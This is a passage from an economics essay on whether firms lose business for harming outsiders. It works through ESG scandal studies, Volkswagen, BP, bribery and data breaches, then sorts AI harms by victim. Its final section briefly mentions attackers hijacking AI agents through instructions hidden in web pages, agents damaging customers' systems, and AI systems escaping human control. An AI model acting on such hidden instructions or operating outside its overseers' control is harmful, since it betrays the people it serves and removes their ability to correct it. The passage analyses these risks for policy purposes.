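| Meier and colleagues | Monthly sales of 73,013 products from 132 firms, 2008–2019 | All negative ESG news except governance | −1.1% per story, or −10% against matched products |
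| Duan and colleagues | Visits to shops of 266 listed firms, 2018–2020 | All ESG incidents | −1.2% in the next month |
| Dube and colleagues | Visits to shops | Negative ESG news | No average change |

### Why do the results differ?

The answer depends partly on which news a study counts. Houston and colleagues counted a scandal only when RepRisk's 0-to-100 index of a firm's exposure to bad news jumped by more than 25 points in a month. The index reflects how serious, new and widely reported the news is, so large jumps tend to come from stories that shoppers might hear about. These scandals may be more like the 76 prominent incidents in Christensen and colleagues' sample than like the other 2,363.

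The studies also cover different firms. Meier and colleagues note that the average firm in the Christensen sample is small, privately owned and based outside the United States. Shoppers who have never heard of a brand's owner can't connect the owner's misconduct with the brand's products. But the household data also include private firms and still show a large fall, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

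Tracking products instead of brands may also make the fall in sales look larger. When a firm replaces an old shampoo with a new one, sales of the old one drop while the brand's total sales hold steady. Comparison products are also replaced, but the large firms that attract most bad news may replace theirs more often.

The choice of comparison matters at least as much. Matching brands more closely removed almost three quarters of the 5.8 percent fall that Christensen and colleagues first found. The two estimates from Meier and colleagues also differ widely. The lower one gives the effect of one more story and measures each product against its own average for the calendar year, which hides any lasting fall. The higher one compares firms in the news with firms that had no bad news for at least six months. The matched products had been growing at similar rates, but firms that go that long without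 bad news may differ in other ways.

The household estimates have a different weakness. Before the scandal, a household spent an average of about 59 cents a month on an affected product, counting months without a purchase. Depending on the method, this fell by 2.3 to 6.4 cents more than spending on the comparison products. But a product entered the sample only if the household had bought it in the previous six months, and people often buy something once and never again, so spending would decline somewhat even without a scandal. Spending on affected products also started 3.6 cents higher than on the others. If spending on every product in the sample fell by a quarter, it would therefore fall by 0.9 cents more for affected products, regardless of the news.

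Houston and colleagues also analyzed each product's total sales, which avoids this problem, and found that sales fell by about 8 percent. For that test, however, they used unrelated types of product as the comparison.

The result from Duan and colleagues is less certain than a test statistic of about 30 would normally make it. Their sample has 11 million monthly observations of shops, but the shops belong to only 266 firms, and a scandal hits all of a firm's shops at once. Their test allows for chance events that affect all shops in a county in the same month, but not for those that affect all shops of one firm, such as a failed product launch. This omission makes the estimate look much more precise than it is, and may help explain why Dube and colleagues found no average effect in the same kind of phone data.

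None of these numbers alone is enough to support my best reading of them, but they are roughly similar in size.

A typical incident probably reduces a firm's sales by about 1 percent or less for a few weeks or months, while a widely reported scandal may reduce them by several percent.

Meier and colleagues cite a survey in which 42 percent of consumers said they had chosen products on environmental or social grounds. Christensen and colleagues write in a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that their results cast doubt on such answers.

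### What would the lost sales cost?

The juice maker saves $6 million by dumping its waste. Parents pay it $11 million a year, of which $1 million is profit. If its sales fell by 10 percent for six months, the highest of the estimates, it would lose $550,000 in revenue but only about $50,000 in profit. Even if those customers never came back, the lost profit would be $100,000 a year, worth $1 million today, so the dumping would still be profitable unless a court intervened.

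The same arithmetic helps reconcile the sales studies with the share price studies. If a firm worth 20 times its annual profit loses a tenth of that profit for six months, its value should fall by 0.25 percent. Profit can fall faster than sales, because rent and salaries stay the same, but even if profit fell by a fifth, the firm's value would fall by only 0.5 percent. The study of 225 human rights accusations could not rule out an average loss of 0.7 percent over five days. Shoppers may therefore react to harm to outsiders without lowering the share price enough for an event study to detect.

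### Harm to customers or harm to others?

A fall in sales after bad news challenges the standard view only if the news was about harm to people who aren't the firm's customers. None of the five studies sorts its incidents by victim, because RepRisk classifies news by issue.

Several of the researchers tried to separate harm to customers from harm to other people. Duan and colleagues removed incidents related to products and still found fewer visits. Meier and colleagues included news stories about unsafe products, but sales also fell when they counted environmental and social stories separately. Houston and colleagues say they excluded product scandals from their main test, but the total of more than 1,600 events in their conclusion matches a count that includes those scandals.

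The best evidence is a breakdown by issue in Houston and colleagues' paper. The table below lists every issue with at least 40 scandals. The victims column is an approximate sorting that does not come from their paper.

| Main issue | Usual victims | Scandals | Change in spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products that harm health or the environment | Mostly customers | 546 | −5.8% |
| Misleading communication | Mostly customers | 87 | −6.7% |
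| Anti-competitive practices | Customers | 62 | −3.1% |
| Local pollution | Outsiders | 140 | −3.3% |
| Climate change | Outsiders | 115 | −3.9% |
| Human rights abuses | Mostly outsiders | 107 | −6.6% |
| Damage to landscapes | Outsiders | 53 | −0.7% (not significant) |
| Effects on communities | Outsiders | 40 | −3.1% (not significant) |
| Health and safety at work | Employees | 87 | +0.9% (not significant) |
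| Poor employment conditions | Employees | 55 | −4.9% |
| Fraud | Varies | 101 | −1.6% (not significant) |
| Corruption | Varies | 52 | −7.3% |

Spending fell by an average of about 5.7 percent where customers were the usual victims and 3.9 percent where outsiders were, weighting by the number of scandals. The standard view predicts a difference in this direction, but a much larger one. Shoppers seem to have bought less from a juice maker after news about its carbon emissions, even though they had no need to protect themselves from those emissions.

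These figures deserve some caution because the largest category mixes products that poison their users with products that pollute, so some of the victims are not customers. Some results for rarer issues also make little sense. Spending rose by 16 percent after 11 controversies over executive pay and by almost 10 percent after 14 labour disputes. Both results were statistically significant, but high executive pay is unlikely to attract shoppers. As with the shop visits, the significance test probably treats the many products of one company as more independent than they are, so modest differences between the rows may be due to chance.

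Duan and colleagues tested whether shoppers were acting on moral preferences or inferring something about the firm's quality. They reasoned that a warning about quality should matter equally everywhere, whereas moral preferences vary by place. Visits fell about 20 percent more in Democratic-leaning counties. But most of the fall also appeared in Republican counties, so worry about quality could still explain much of it.

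Dube and colleagues have stronger evidence for preferences. They ranked counties by how much residents seemed to care about ESG issues, using measures such as income, education and political ideology. After bad news about a firm, people visited its shops less in the most concerned counties and more in the least concerned ones. Riskier goods wouldn't lead people to visit more often, so some people must have been reacting to the politics of the news. The two reactions offset each other, which explains why there was no average effect.

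### Businesses that buy from other businesses

Most of the fall in sales that Meier and colleagues found came from fewer shops selling the product, and little came from lower sales per shop. A shop could drop out of the count because nobody bought the product there that month or because the retailer had stopped stocking it. If retailers stopped stocking it, part of the apparent consumer reaction was a decision by business buyers.

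Bisetti, She and Žaldokas (*ESG Shocks in Global Supply Chains*) studied such decisions using American customs records, which list the containers each importer receives by sea from each foreign supplier. Their sample covers 1,301 cases between 2010 and 2018 in which a scandal hit a supplier with an American customer. They compared shipments from these suppliers in the three years before and after the scandal with shipments from the same importers' other suppliers and shipments between unaffected firms.

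Over the three years after a scandal, importers bought 11.1 percent fewer containers a year from the supplier. The chance that they ended the relationship rose by half, or 4.2 percentage points. Those that stayed bought 9.5 percent less. The reaction lasted much longer than the four weeks that Christensen and colleagues found among shoppers.

The study also comes closer than the consumer studies to isolating harm to people other than the buyer. Bisetti and colleagues chose environmental and social incidents, such as pollution and human rights abuses, because these mainly hurt local communities. They left out fraud and other governance failures, which might make a buyer doubt that the supplier could deliver. Some victims were the supplier's own workers, who are its counterparties but not its customers.

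A scandal can reduce shipments even if no buyer objects to it. Regulators may close a polluting factory, for example, or workers may walk out. Bisetti and colleagues therefore compared different customers of the same supplier. Some cut their purchases more than others, which a closed factory would not explain. The comparison shows that buyers' choices mattered, but not how much of the 11.1 percent they account for.

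Suppliers that lost more trade later improved their environmental and social scores more, and some won back their customers. Bisetti and colleagues think the threat of losing trade made suppliers behave better. RepRisk's scores can improve simply because old news ages, but suppliers that lost no trade showed no such improvement. Scores may also improve because a supplier with less business attracts less attention from reporters.

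Duan and colleagues also claim that retailers improved their conduct after losing visitors. However, they report a positive coefficient on a score where higher numbers mean greater risk, which, taken literally, means the retailers' conduct got worse.

### When do buyers act?

Buyers can react only to harm they hear about. In the study by Dube and colleagues, the average shopper did cut visits when national or global media covered the news, and an earlier version found a stronger reaction where more local newspapers were available. Meier and colleagues found that a worse environmental and social rating reduced sales more when negative news stories about the firm had also increased. Advertising, by contrast, strengthened the reward for good conduct but not the penalty for bad conduct.

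It is less clear whether more serious harm provokes a stronger reaction once the news is out. Duan and colleagues found a larger fall in visits after incidents that RepRisk rated more severe, but Meier and colleagues found no additional fall in sales. Firms with no incident in the previous year lost more of their visits, about 5 percent compared with 1.2 percent for firms that had one. Shoppers may learn more from a respected firm's first scandal, though Flammer found the opposite pattern in share prices.

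Buyers also react more when switching is easy. The fall in visits was about 75 percent larger where a competitor had a shop in the same county. Importers cut their purchases more in industries with more global competition. As in defence contracting, a lack of alternatives protects a firm, whether it has harmed its customers or other people.

Local politics usually has a modest effect on how buyers respond to a firm's conduct. Meier and colleagues found that the link between a firm's rating and its sales was about 7 percent stronger in counties where the Democratic vote was 14 percentage points higher, and about 8 percent stronger where average income was $17,390 higher. However, Houston and colleagues found that the quarter of households that spent the most on shopping reacted less to scandals than the rest, so income may matter less than the kind of place people live in. A chain with shops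 in both liberal and conservative areas may lose visitors in one and gain them in the other.

The pressure on business buyers seems to come mainly from their own shareholders. Share prices of American importers fell by about 0.1 percent around news of a supplier's scandal. Listed importers then cut their purchases more than private ones did. The cuts were larger at listed importers where investors concerned about environmental and social issues held more of the shares, and where shareholders had put forward proposals on those issues. Importers in industries that sell to the general public did not react significantly more than others, so Bisetti and colleagues found little sign that fear of consumer boycotts was the cause. A supplier that sells mainly to private companies therefore has less trade at risk.

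## What happens when one wrong hurts both customers and strangers?

Suppose the juice maker promises on its bottles to treat all its waste, and parents respond by paying $12 million a year for the juice instead of $11 million. If the firm then dumps its waste for a year, it harms fishermen and, because it broke its promise, also wrongs the parents. Their juice is as wholesome as ever, but they paid extra for a clean river and didn't get one. Once they find out, they go back to paying $11 million. The firm loses $1 million a year, worth $10 million today at an interest rate of 10 percent, which is more than the $6 million it saved by dumping.

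A firm might therefore lose business when it breaks a promise to its counterparties about other people's welfare, as well as when it harms the counterparties directly. This rule is broader than "customers only". The two rules often predict the same outcome, but a few well-studied scandals help distinguish them.

### Volkswagen's diesel fraud

On 18 September 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. Volkswagen soon admitted that the software was in 11 million cars worldwide.

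Most of the people who breathed the fumes were not Volkswagen customers, but the company had also deceived its customers by advertising the cars as "clean diesel". In Resources for the Future's *Valuing Private Goods with Public Benefits*, an environmental economist who had driven one for nearly 100,000 miles complains of buying it in the false belief that a lively, fuel-efficient car could also be fairly green. Owners also had more selfish worries. The software had improved fuel economy by turning off the emissions controls, so a repair might make the car use more fuel, and the car might be harder to sell.

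Ater and Yoseph (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Fraud on the Used Car Market*, report that Volkswagen's shares fell by nearly 35 percent and that shareholders had lost almost $45 billion by 2 October. The company at first set aside €6.5 billion for fines and recalls, but had raised this to €29 billion by the end of 2018. The residual depends on how much of that bill investors foresaw. At about $1.12 to the euro, roughly the rate at the time, the possibilities are:

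| If investors expected the company to pay | In dollars | Residual | Share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first provision, €6.5 billion | $7 billion | $38 billion | 84% |
| The provision at the end of 2015, €16.2 billion | $18 billion | $27 billion | 60% |
| The provision at the end of 2018, €29 billion | $32 billion | $13 billion | 28% |

Even the smallest residual includes some losses that are not reputational. For example, American buyers of a 2010 diesel Jetta got a tax credit of about $1,300 because the car was supposedly clean. Volkswagen could expect to lose the profits it had made from such subsidies, regardless of its reputation.

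Volkswagen's legal costs also mix compensation for customers with payments for harm to others. Kuo and Shu (2021), in *The Impact of Volkswagen Dieselgate on the Taiwanese Automotive Market*, break down $15.3 billion of the American costs: about $10 billion to compensate car owners, $2.7 billion for environmental damage, $2 billion for zero-emission technology and $0.6 billion for states. About two thirds of this money was therefore for owners, and much less was for the harm to everyone else. The payments seem to have more than covered the owners' losses. Auto Remarketing's *Study shows VW diesel owners to be compensated ‘handsomely’* reports that their cars had lost an average of $2,017 in value, while they were due $5,100 to $10,000 each.

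### Were car buyers punishing the pollution or the lie?

Sales figures are more helpful than the share price because they show which buyers left and what they bought instead. In Taiwan, Kuo and Shu found that private buyers registered about 21 to 36 percent fewer new Volkswagens in the year after the scandal than other brands' sales would predict. (They report 23 to 44 percent, but that treats log differences as percentages.) Sales recovered after a year. Taxi drivers, leasing firms and transport companies showed no clear reaction. These businesses care about running costs and resale value, so they should have bought fewer too if the fraud had made the cars much worse as machines. Private buyers were probably reacting to something else, such as the fumes or the deception.

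In *When guilt fades*, Valletta, Parrotta and colleagues (2026) summarise their study of new car registrations in 19 countries. Sales of the affected models fell by roughly 50 to 60 percentage points more in countries where people worried more about the environment, such as Canada and Britain, than where they worried less. How strictly a society enforces its norms in general made no difference. Here too, sales had largely recovered within a year.

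This could mean that buyers were punishing harm to other people, but it could also mean that they were reacting to being deceived themselves, because the "clean diesel" promise had misled environmentally minded buyers most. Someone who never cared about nitrogen oxides loses little on learning that the car emits more of them.

The buyers' next choices also don't look much like punishment, because they avoided a particular car more than the company. Many stayed with the Volkswagen group, buying a Polo instead of a Golf, or a Škoda Octavia instead of a Passat. Some may not have known that Volkswagen owns Škoda, but those who chose a Polo knew they were buying a Volkswagen.

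Evidence from Germany suggests that buyers reacted more to Volkswagen's deception than to its pollution. Hasan, Noth and Tonzer (2023), in *Cultural Norms and Corporate Fraud*, found that registrations of new Volkswagens fell more in counties with a Protestant majority. In survey data, Protestants responded more negatively than Catholics to fraud, but not to environmental problems. If pollution had been the main grievance, the two groups would have had no obvious reason to differ.

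In *Protest! Die Rolle kultureller Prägung im Volkswagenskandal*, Noth and Tonzer (2020) put the difference between the counties at only 0.8 percentage points of all new registrations, at a time when Volkswagen had 38 percent of the market. They calculate that Volkswagen lost sales of about 1,000 cars, worth €35 million, over two and a half years as a result. That looks too low, because it assumes that each county's loss over the whole period was 2.5 cars, which is 1 percent of a typical county's registrations in a single month. Over 30 months, the loss would be 75 cars in each Protestant county. The comparison can only show which counties reacted more strongly, not how much business Volkswagen lost in Germany as a whole.

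Refusing to buy a used car is a poor way to punish Volkswagen, because the money goes to the car's previous owner. Yet Ater and Yoseph found that in Israel the resale price of the manipulated cars fell by 6 percent and the number sold by 18 percent, compared with other makers' diesels. Private sellers accounted for nearly all of the drop in sales. Ater and Yoseph suggest that buyers had begun to doubt the cars' quality, and that companies could reassure them with a warranty while private owners could not. Some owners then kept their cars instead of accepting a lower price.

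The doubts also extended to Volkswagens that weren't involved in the cheating. Che, Katayama and Lee (2023), in *Product-Harm Crises and Spillover Effects*, studied auctions on the American eBay site. Prices fell by about 14 percent for Volkswagen diesels from 2000 to 2008, which complied with the rules, and by about 9 percent for its petrol cars. Buyers learned nothing from the news about petrol cars' emissions, so concern about air pollution can't easily explain why those cars lost value. Buyers may have wondered what else Volkswagen had lied about, or simply liked the brand less.

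Buyers may even have come to distrust other German carmakers. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimates that in the United States the Volkswagen scandal reduced what consumers would pay for other German makes by $2,057 a car, and cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6 percent. Buyers had little reason to boycott BMW to punish Volkswagen, but they might have suspected that BMW's claims about its engines were false as well. These estimates are surprisingly large, however. Kuo and Shu found no such effect on BMW or Mercedes-Benz in Taiwan, and Che and colleagues found little sign of one on eBay.

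The fall in resale prices was not universal either. Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* reports that in Britain a year later, the share of its original value that a Volkswagen kept after three years had fallen by 2.7 percent, compared with just over 2 percent for all makes.

The evidence suggests that Volkswagen lost sales more because it deceived its customers than because its fumes harmed the people who breathed them. Although the deception was about those fumes, a company that was honest about selling equally dirty diesels would have harmed the same outsiders without giving its customers this reason to leave.

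### BP's petrol after the oil spill

In April 2010 an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig sank. About 206 million gallons of oil leaked before BP and its contractors brought the well under control. The spill did not affect the petrol at BP's filling stations, so drivers had no need to protect themselves by buying elsewhere. If reputational penalties depend only on harm to customers, drivers should have kept buying from BP as before.

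*Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014) compares BP stations in the eastern and central United States with other brands' stations in postal areas that had no BP station. It excludes BP's immediate neighbours because they might have gained BP's customers or matched its price cuts. The volume data cover only drivers who pay with a fleet card, such as employees of small businesses, but the prices are the ones every driver paid.

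| | Price per gallon | Sales to fleet card holders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest monthly fall | −2.9 cents (May) | −7.5% (June) |
| Average until BP capped the leak in September | −1.1 cents | −4.2% |
| From then until the end of 2010 | Recovered | Still below normal |

A station's usual markup was about 16 cents a gallon, so the fall in May took up to 18 percent of it. The reaction followed the news closely. Americans' Google searches for "oil spill" peaked on 4 June, around when the price and volume effects were largest.

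This is some of the best evidence that buyers will act on harm to outsiders, but the losses were small compared with BP's legal costs. A hypothetical station that sells 100,000 gallons a month at a markup of 16.3 cents a gallon would make a monthly gross profit of $16,300. The average falls in price and volume would reduce that to about $14,560. Over five months the station would lose about $8,700, and 10,000 such stations would lose $87 million. BP agreed to pay $4 billion to settle the American criminal case alone.

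Much of the loss at the pump may not have reached BP at first, because independent dealers own or lease most American filling stations and sell a refiner's brand under long contracts. A driver who avoided a BP station in disgust may mainly have hurt a local business. The dealers could pass the loss on to BP by changing brands, and BP's share of stations did fall by about 6 percent in areas where it had advertised little.

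BP's share price can't show how much the company lost in reputation beyond its legal costs, because investors had no way of knowing how large those costs would be. The same was true of Union Carbide after Bhopal. Investors also marked down companies that had spilled nothing. Heflin and Wallace (2017), in *The BP Oil Spill*, studied oil and gas firms drilling in American waters and found that those with fuller environmental disclosures lost less value. Investors had reason to expect stricter rules for all these firms, even though drivers had no reason to punish them.

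### What BP's green advertising did

Between 2000 and 2008, BP ran a campaign called "Beyond Petroleum". It adopted a green and yellow sun as its logo and presented itself as an oil company that cared about the environment. The campaign seems to have worked, since a third of Americans surveyed in 2008 considered BP a green brand.

Barrage and colleagues found that prices fell less in areas where BP had advertised more, and that advertising protected prices more in places where more people bought hybrid cars or supported environmental groups. If firms lose customers because they break promises, BP should instead have suffered most where people had seen the most advertising.

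Because BP might have advertised more in places that already liked it, Barrage and colleagues used elections to isolate the effect of advertising. Political campaigns buy up advertising space, so areas with more elections for mayor, governor or senator between 2000 and 2008 had less BP advertising, for reasons unrelated to how drivers felt about the company. They estimate that an extra $3.6 million of advertising in an area reduced the spill's effect on prices by 1.44 cents a gallon, enough to cancel the average fall. They found no matching effect on the volume of petrol sold, but their volume data cover only fleet-card purchases.

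Their explanation is that the advertising persuaded drivers that the spill was bad luck. By the time a commission traced it to a series of mistakes by BP and its contractors, some of which had saved them time and money, most drivers had made up their minds. Nobody could attribute Volkswagen's software to bad luck, because engineers had to write it, and the company admitted this within days.

Volkswagen's promise was also more specific than BP's. It was a claim about each car that anyone with the right equipment could test. BP mostly promoted an image of the company, so even an attentive customer would have found it hard to say exactly which promise the spill had broken.

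### Bribery with and without accounting fraud

Bribing foreign officials mostly harms outsiders, while accounting fraud harms the company's own investors. Comparing bribery cases with and without accounting fraud therefore shows how much harming investors adds to the reputational penalty.

*Foreign Bribery* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2017) examines all 143 cases that American authorities brought against listed companies for foreign bribery between 1978 and May 2013. In 13 of them, the authorities also brought charges of financial fraud not directly related to the bribes.

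| | Bribery alone (130 firms) | Bribery and financial fraud (13 firms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average fall in share value | 2.6% | 33.1% |
| Average reputational penalty | Negligible | 18.8% |

Karpoff and colleagues went further than the earlier comparison of one-day price falls in bribery cases by subtracting legal costs and the correction of inflated share prices. Across all 143 firms, the average reputational penalty was 1.0 percent. If the other 130 firms had suffered no penalty, the 13 fraud cases alone would have produced an average of 1.7 percent, so the average for those 130 must have been slightly below zero. This means their value fell by less than they eventually paid in fines and legal expenses for the bribery.

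The firms that also committed fraud had paid larger bribes for larger benefits, and 13 is a small sample. But a difference of 30 percentage points is too large for somewhat bigger bribes to explain, and the fraud group's penalty is similar to what other firms lose for false accounting.

Even when they were caught, the bribery-only firms gained an average of 0.4 percent of their market value from bribery, after fines and all other costs. Karpoff and colleagues compare bribery with environmental violations, where the law also imposes almost all of the cost.

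Sampath, Gardberg and Rahman, in *Corporate Reputation’s Invisible Hand*, reached a much higher estimate. They studied firms under investigation for bribery between 1978 and 2010, and attributed 81.8% of the lost share value to reputation. But they divided the loss only among regulatory penalties, class action settlements and reputation, so the reputational part includes any correction of inflated share prices and any profits the firm could no longer earn through bribes. Their figure is also a share of $60.61 billion in combined losses, so a few large firms that had committed accounting fraud as well could account for much of it. The lower estimate is more convincing for bribery alone.

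These results fit either rule. Few companies promise their customers that they never pay bribes, so customers have little reason to feel cheated when one does. But published accounts are a direct promise to investors.

### Whose data did the hackers take?

When hackers steal a company's records, the victims may be paying customers, employees, or people who pay the company nothing, such as users of a free website. Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026), in *Hacking corporate reputations*, studied how each group reacts and what firms do about it. They chose data breaches as a clean test of reputation because, they argued, a breach reveals little about a firm's finances or the quality of its products. That is true of a sofa maker, but keeping records safe is part of the service a bank or phone company sells, so a breach there does reveal something about quality.

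Share prices fell by 1 to 1.5 percent around a breach, a drop small enough that lawsuits and security repairs could explain much of it. In surveys, consumers also rated the firm's brands lower.

*Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches* (Lending, Minnick and Schorno, 2018) reports that banks lost deposits after data breaches and that other breached firms lost sales, which suggests that customers left. A depositor who moves to another bank is protecting herself, as the price premium theory predicts.

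Makridis (2020), in *Any Publicity is Good Publicity?*, found that an average-sized breach raised the "brand power and familiarity" of 43 firms by 13 to 22 percent. That could coexist with a loss of trust, because news coverage makes a firm better known, and people can know a name well without trusting the firm with their card details.

Akey and colleagues found that firms raised pay by up to $1,200 per worker after a breach, but only when the hackers had taken employees' own records. Workers whose data were safe got nothing extra, even though their firms had been just as careless. For a firm with 10,000 employees, a raise of $1,200 each would cost $12 million a year. If the firm has to pay this to keep its staff, the raise is a reputational penalty in the strict sense, and it depends on who was harmed.

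Firms also spent money on people unconnected to the breach. They gave an additional $1.85 million a year to charity for four years, and consumer-facing businesses such as travel and media companies did the most to improve their social record. Political donations rose too, especially among firms with large government contracts. Although none of this makes anyone's data safer, managers seem to believe that general goodwill helps keep buyers, and BP's experience suggests they may be right.

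Akey and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,700 damaging ESG events from RepRisk. Share prices again fell by 1 to 1.5 percent, and more customers left. This is at most weak evidence against "customers only". Many ESG events harm outsiders, but others involve unsafe products or mistreated employees, and the price falls include expected fines. The falls are also about ten times the average for RepRisk incidents in Muktadir-Al-Mukit's much larger sample, so these 2,700 events were probably unusually serious.

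### Is a broken promise what costs a firm?

The rule that firms suffer reputational penalties only for harming their own customers is a good rough guide to where the large losses occur. Bribery cost firms little beyond their legal bills unless they had also deceived their investors, and after data breaches pay rose only where employees were among the victims. The rule is slightly too strict, though, because drivers turned away from BP even though its petrol was fine.

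The looser rule, unlike the strict one, explains why Volkswagen lost so many private customers over a scandal about air pollution. Their cars ran as well as before, but apart from some resale value, they had lost the assurance that their driving did little harm to other people. For buyers who had paid for that assurance, it was part of the product.

The BP case shows that the looser rule also needs limits. A promise about outsiders seems to expose a firm to its customers' anger only if the promise is definite enough for them to see that the firm has broken it and the firm can't blame an accident. Otherwise, the promise may protect the firm.

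This conclusion rests mainly on two companies that differed in other ways. A car costs far more than a tank of petrol, so its buyers have more reason to follow the news. Volkswagen's customers also had worries about repairs and resale that BP's did not. A better test would be a firm that broke a promise purely about other people, such as a coffee brand that lied about what it paid farmers. The coffee would taste the same and nobody would resell it, so any customers who left would be reacting to the farmers' treatment or to the lie. Comparing that brand with one that paid farmers just as badly but never promised otherwise would show how much the lie added.

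## Who is harmed when AI systems fail or are misused?

Firms seem to lose business mainly when they harm or deceive the people they trade with. How well the threat of losing business protects the public from AI therefore depends on whether the victims trade with the developer, the company that trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, warn that many potential harms fall on third parties, which may leave companies with too little incentive to prevent them. Some of the worst harms do fall on third parties, but customers suffer many of the others.

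### Who trades with an AI developer?

Subscribers who pay a monthly fee are the simplest example of an AI company's counterparties. Businesses buy access to build the model into their own products or have it write software. Cloud companies rent out the computers that run the models, and often resell access to them. Employees and investors are counterparties too. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so its investors now include public shareholders.

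Free users are harder to classify. They pay nothing, but a developer may earn money by showing them ads, learn from their conversations or hope they will subscribe later. That makes them counterparties, but weak ones, because when a free user leaves, the developer loses little and saves the cost of answering her questions.

Some people are affected by a model but have no dealings with its developer. A hospital, for example, may use software that another company built on the model. If the software misleads a doctor, the patient can complain to the hospital, the hospital can complain to the software company, and that company can switch to another model. The developer may then lose a sale because of the patient's harm. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an employer's AI tool has less influence, because the employer may never find out that it lost a good candidate.

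### Sorting the harms

Most of the harms listed below are from the assessment by Bengio and colleagues. The last column shows the result of the earlier test, which asks whether leaving makes a customer safer.

| Harm | Usual victims | Does leaving reduce a customer's own risk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False or dangerous advice | Users | Yes |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Users | Yes, but dependent users may not want to leave |
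| Leaked conversations or records | Users and the people they wrote about | Yes, for data they have not yet handed over |
| An agent that damages its own customer's systems | Business customers | Yes |
| Fake sexual images | Mostly women and girls who never used the product | No |
| Fraud and cyberattacks that a model makes easier | Anyone | No |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Anyone | Barely |
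| Loss of control | Anyone, perhaps everyone | Barely |

The first four harms mostly come from a product that works badly. Models have invented court cases that lawyers then cited. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. Agents, AI systems that take actions such as running code or sending messages, can do damage before anyone checks their work. An attacker can also hijack a customer's agent by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

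When people use AI to make fake images or commit fraud, the product usually works as they intended, and someone else is harmed. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent said someone had made fake intimate images of them. Criminals also clone the voice of a relative or a company director to trick people into sending money.

The last two harms could be far larger. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, but some think it could end in human extinction.

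### What incident databases count

The best available counts of victims come from databases of news reports about harm from AI. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) read 499 incidents from two such databases to see who was harmed. All involved generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. The most common cause, in 198 cases, was a user who set out to harm somebody, often with faked images or voices. When users were the victims, the most common cause was hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact.

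Users rank much higher in other counts. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) sorted 962 incidents involving all kinds of AI. Members of the public were among the victims in 39 percent, users in 35 percent and vulnerable people in 34 percent, with some incidents counted in more than one group. *AI Harmonics* (2025) found that users and vulnerable groups suffered the most recorded harms, and investors almost none. In an earlier analysis of 639 incidents, which Li and colleagues discuss, Velázquez and colleagues concluded that the vast majority harmed the person using the system.

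Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies covered different kinds of AI. Richards and colleagues found users among the victims in 76 percent of incidents where a large technology company had both built and run the system. These incidents mainly involved social media feeds and Tesla cars, including 41 Tesla crashes. A Tesla driver is a customer, but her crash reveals little about who suffers when a chatbot fails or a criminal uses it. The sample of Li and colleagues is closer to what AI developers sell. Their method also differed from that of Velázquez and colleagues, who had language models do the sorting.

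None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of how harm is actually distributed. The databases depend on journalists, who like surprising stories and mostly write in English. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, make good stories, whereas a company whose AI agent has corrupted its accounts has good reason to keep quiet. Yet the databases also miss most deepfake victims. The ten-country survey found about 350 victims (2.2 percent of 16,000 people), nearly as many as the incidents of every kind in Li and colleagues' sample. Each incident also counts once, whether it hurt one person or thousands. Where the outcome was unclear, Li and colleagues assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed that this was the wrong decision.

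Misuse is also common in a newer and much larger collection. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents up to September 2026. They classed 43 percent as the work of malicious people and 13 percent as failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves. About two thirds of the incidents came from a database that gathers news reports automatically. Li and colleagues had avoided the database for that reason, but Allmendinger and colleagues screened its reports before using them.

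In 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents, no organisation could be named as the system's provider or deployer. Customers cannot leave a developer if nobody knows which one was involved. Some developers also have no sales to lose. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind fake nude images, it was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run without paying its maker.

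### Which harms do companies warn investors about?

American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues used this requirement to test which AI harms companies expect to cost them money. They matched 1,901 incidents with filings the companies involved made before and after.

The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as wrong answers and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. For example, in November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned investors in its filings about the first kind of harm but not the second.

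This suggests that companies worry more about harms that affect them, but the evidence is indirect. A company may disclose a risk because it fears fines and lawsuits rather than the loss of customers. Many of the warnings are also boilerplate, and only about 1 percent of incidents led a company to add anything specific about what had happened. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76 percent of the matched incidents, while OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they were privately owned.

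Fraud is an exception. The filings omitted the risk in 42 percent of fraud cases. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that the losses fall on the scam's victims and rarely reach the company whose systems the criminals use, partly because the law largely shields online platforms from liability for what others post.

### Would cancelling a subscription make anyone safer?

More than a billion people now use AI, so a disaster that struck people at random would kill many of a large developer's own customers. But leaving the developer would do almost nothing to protect them.

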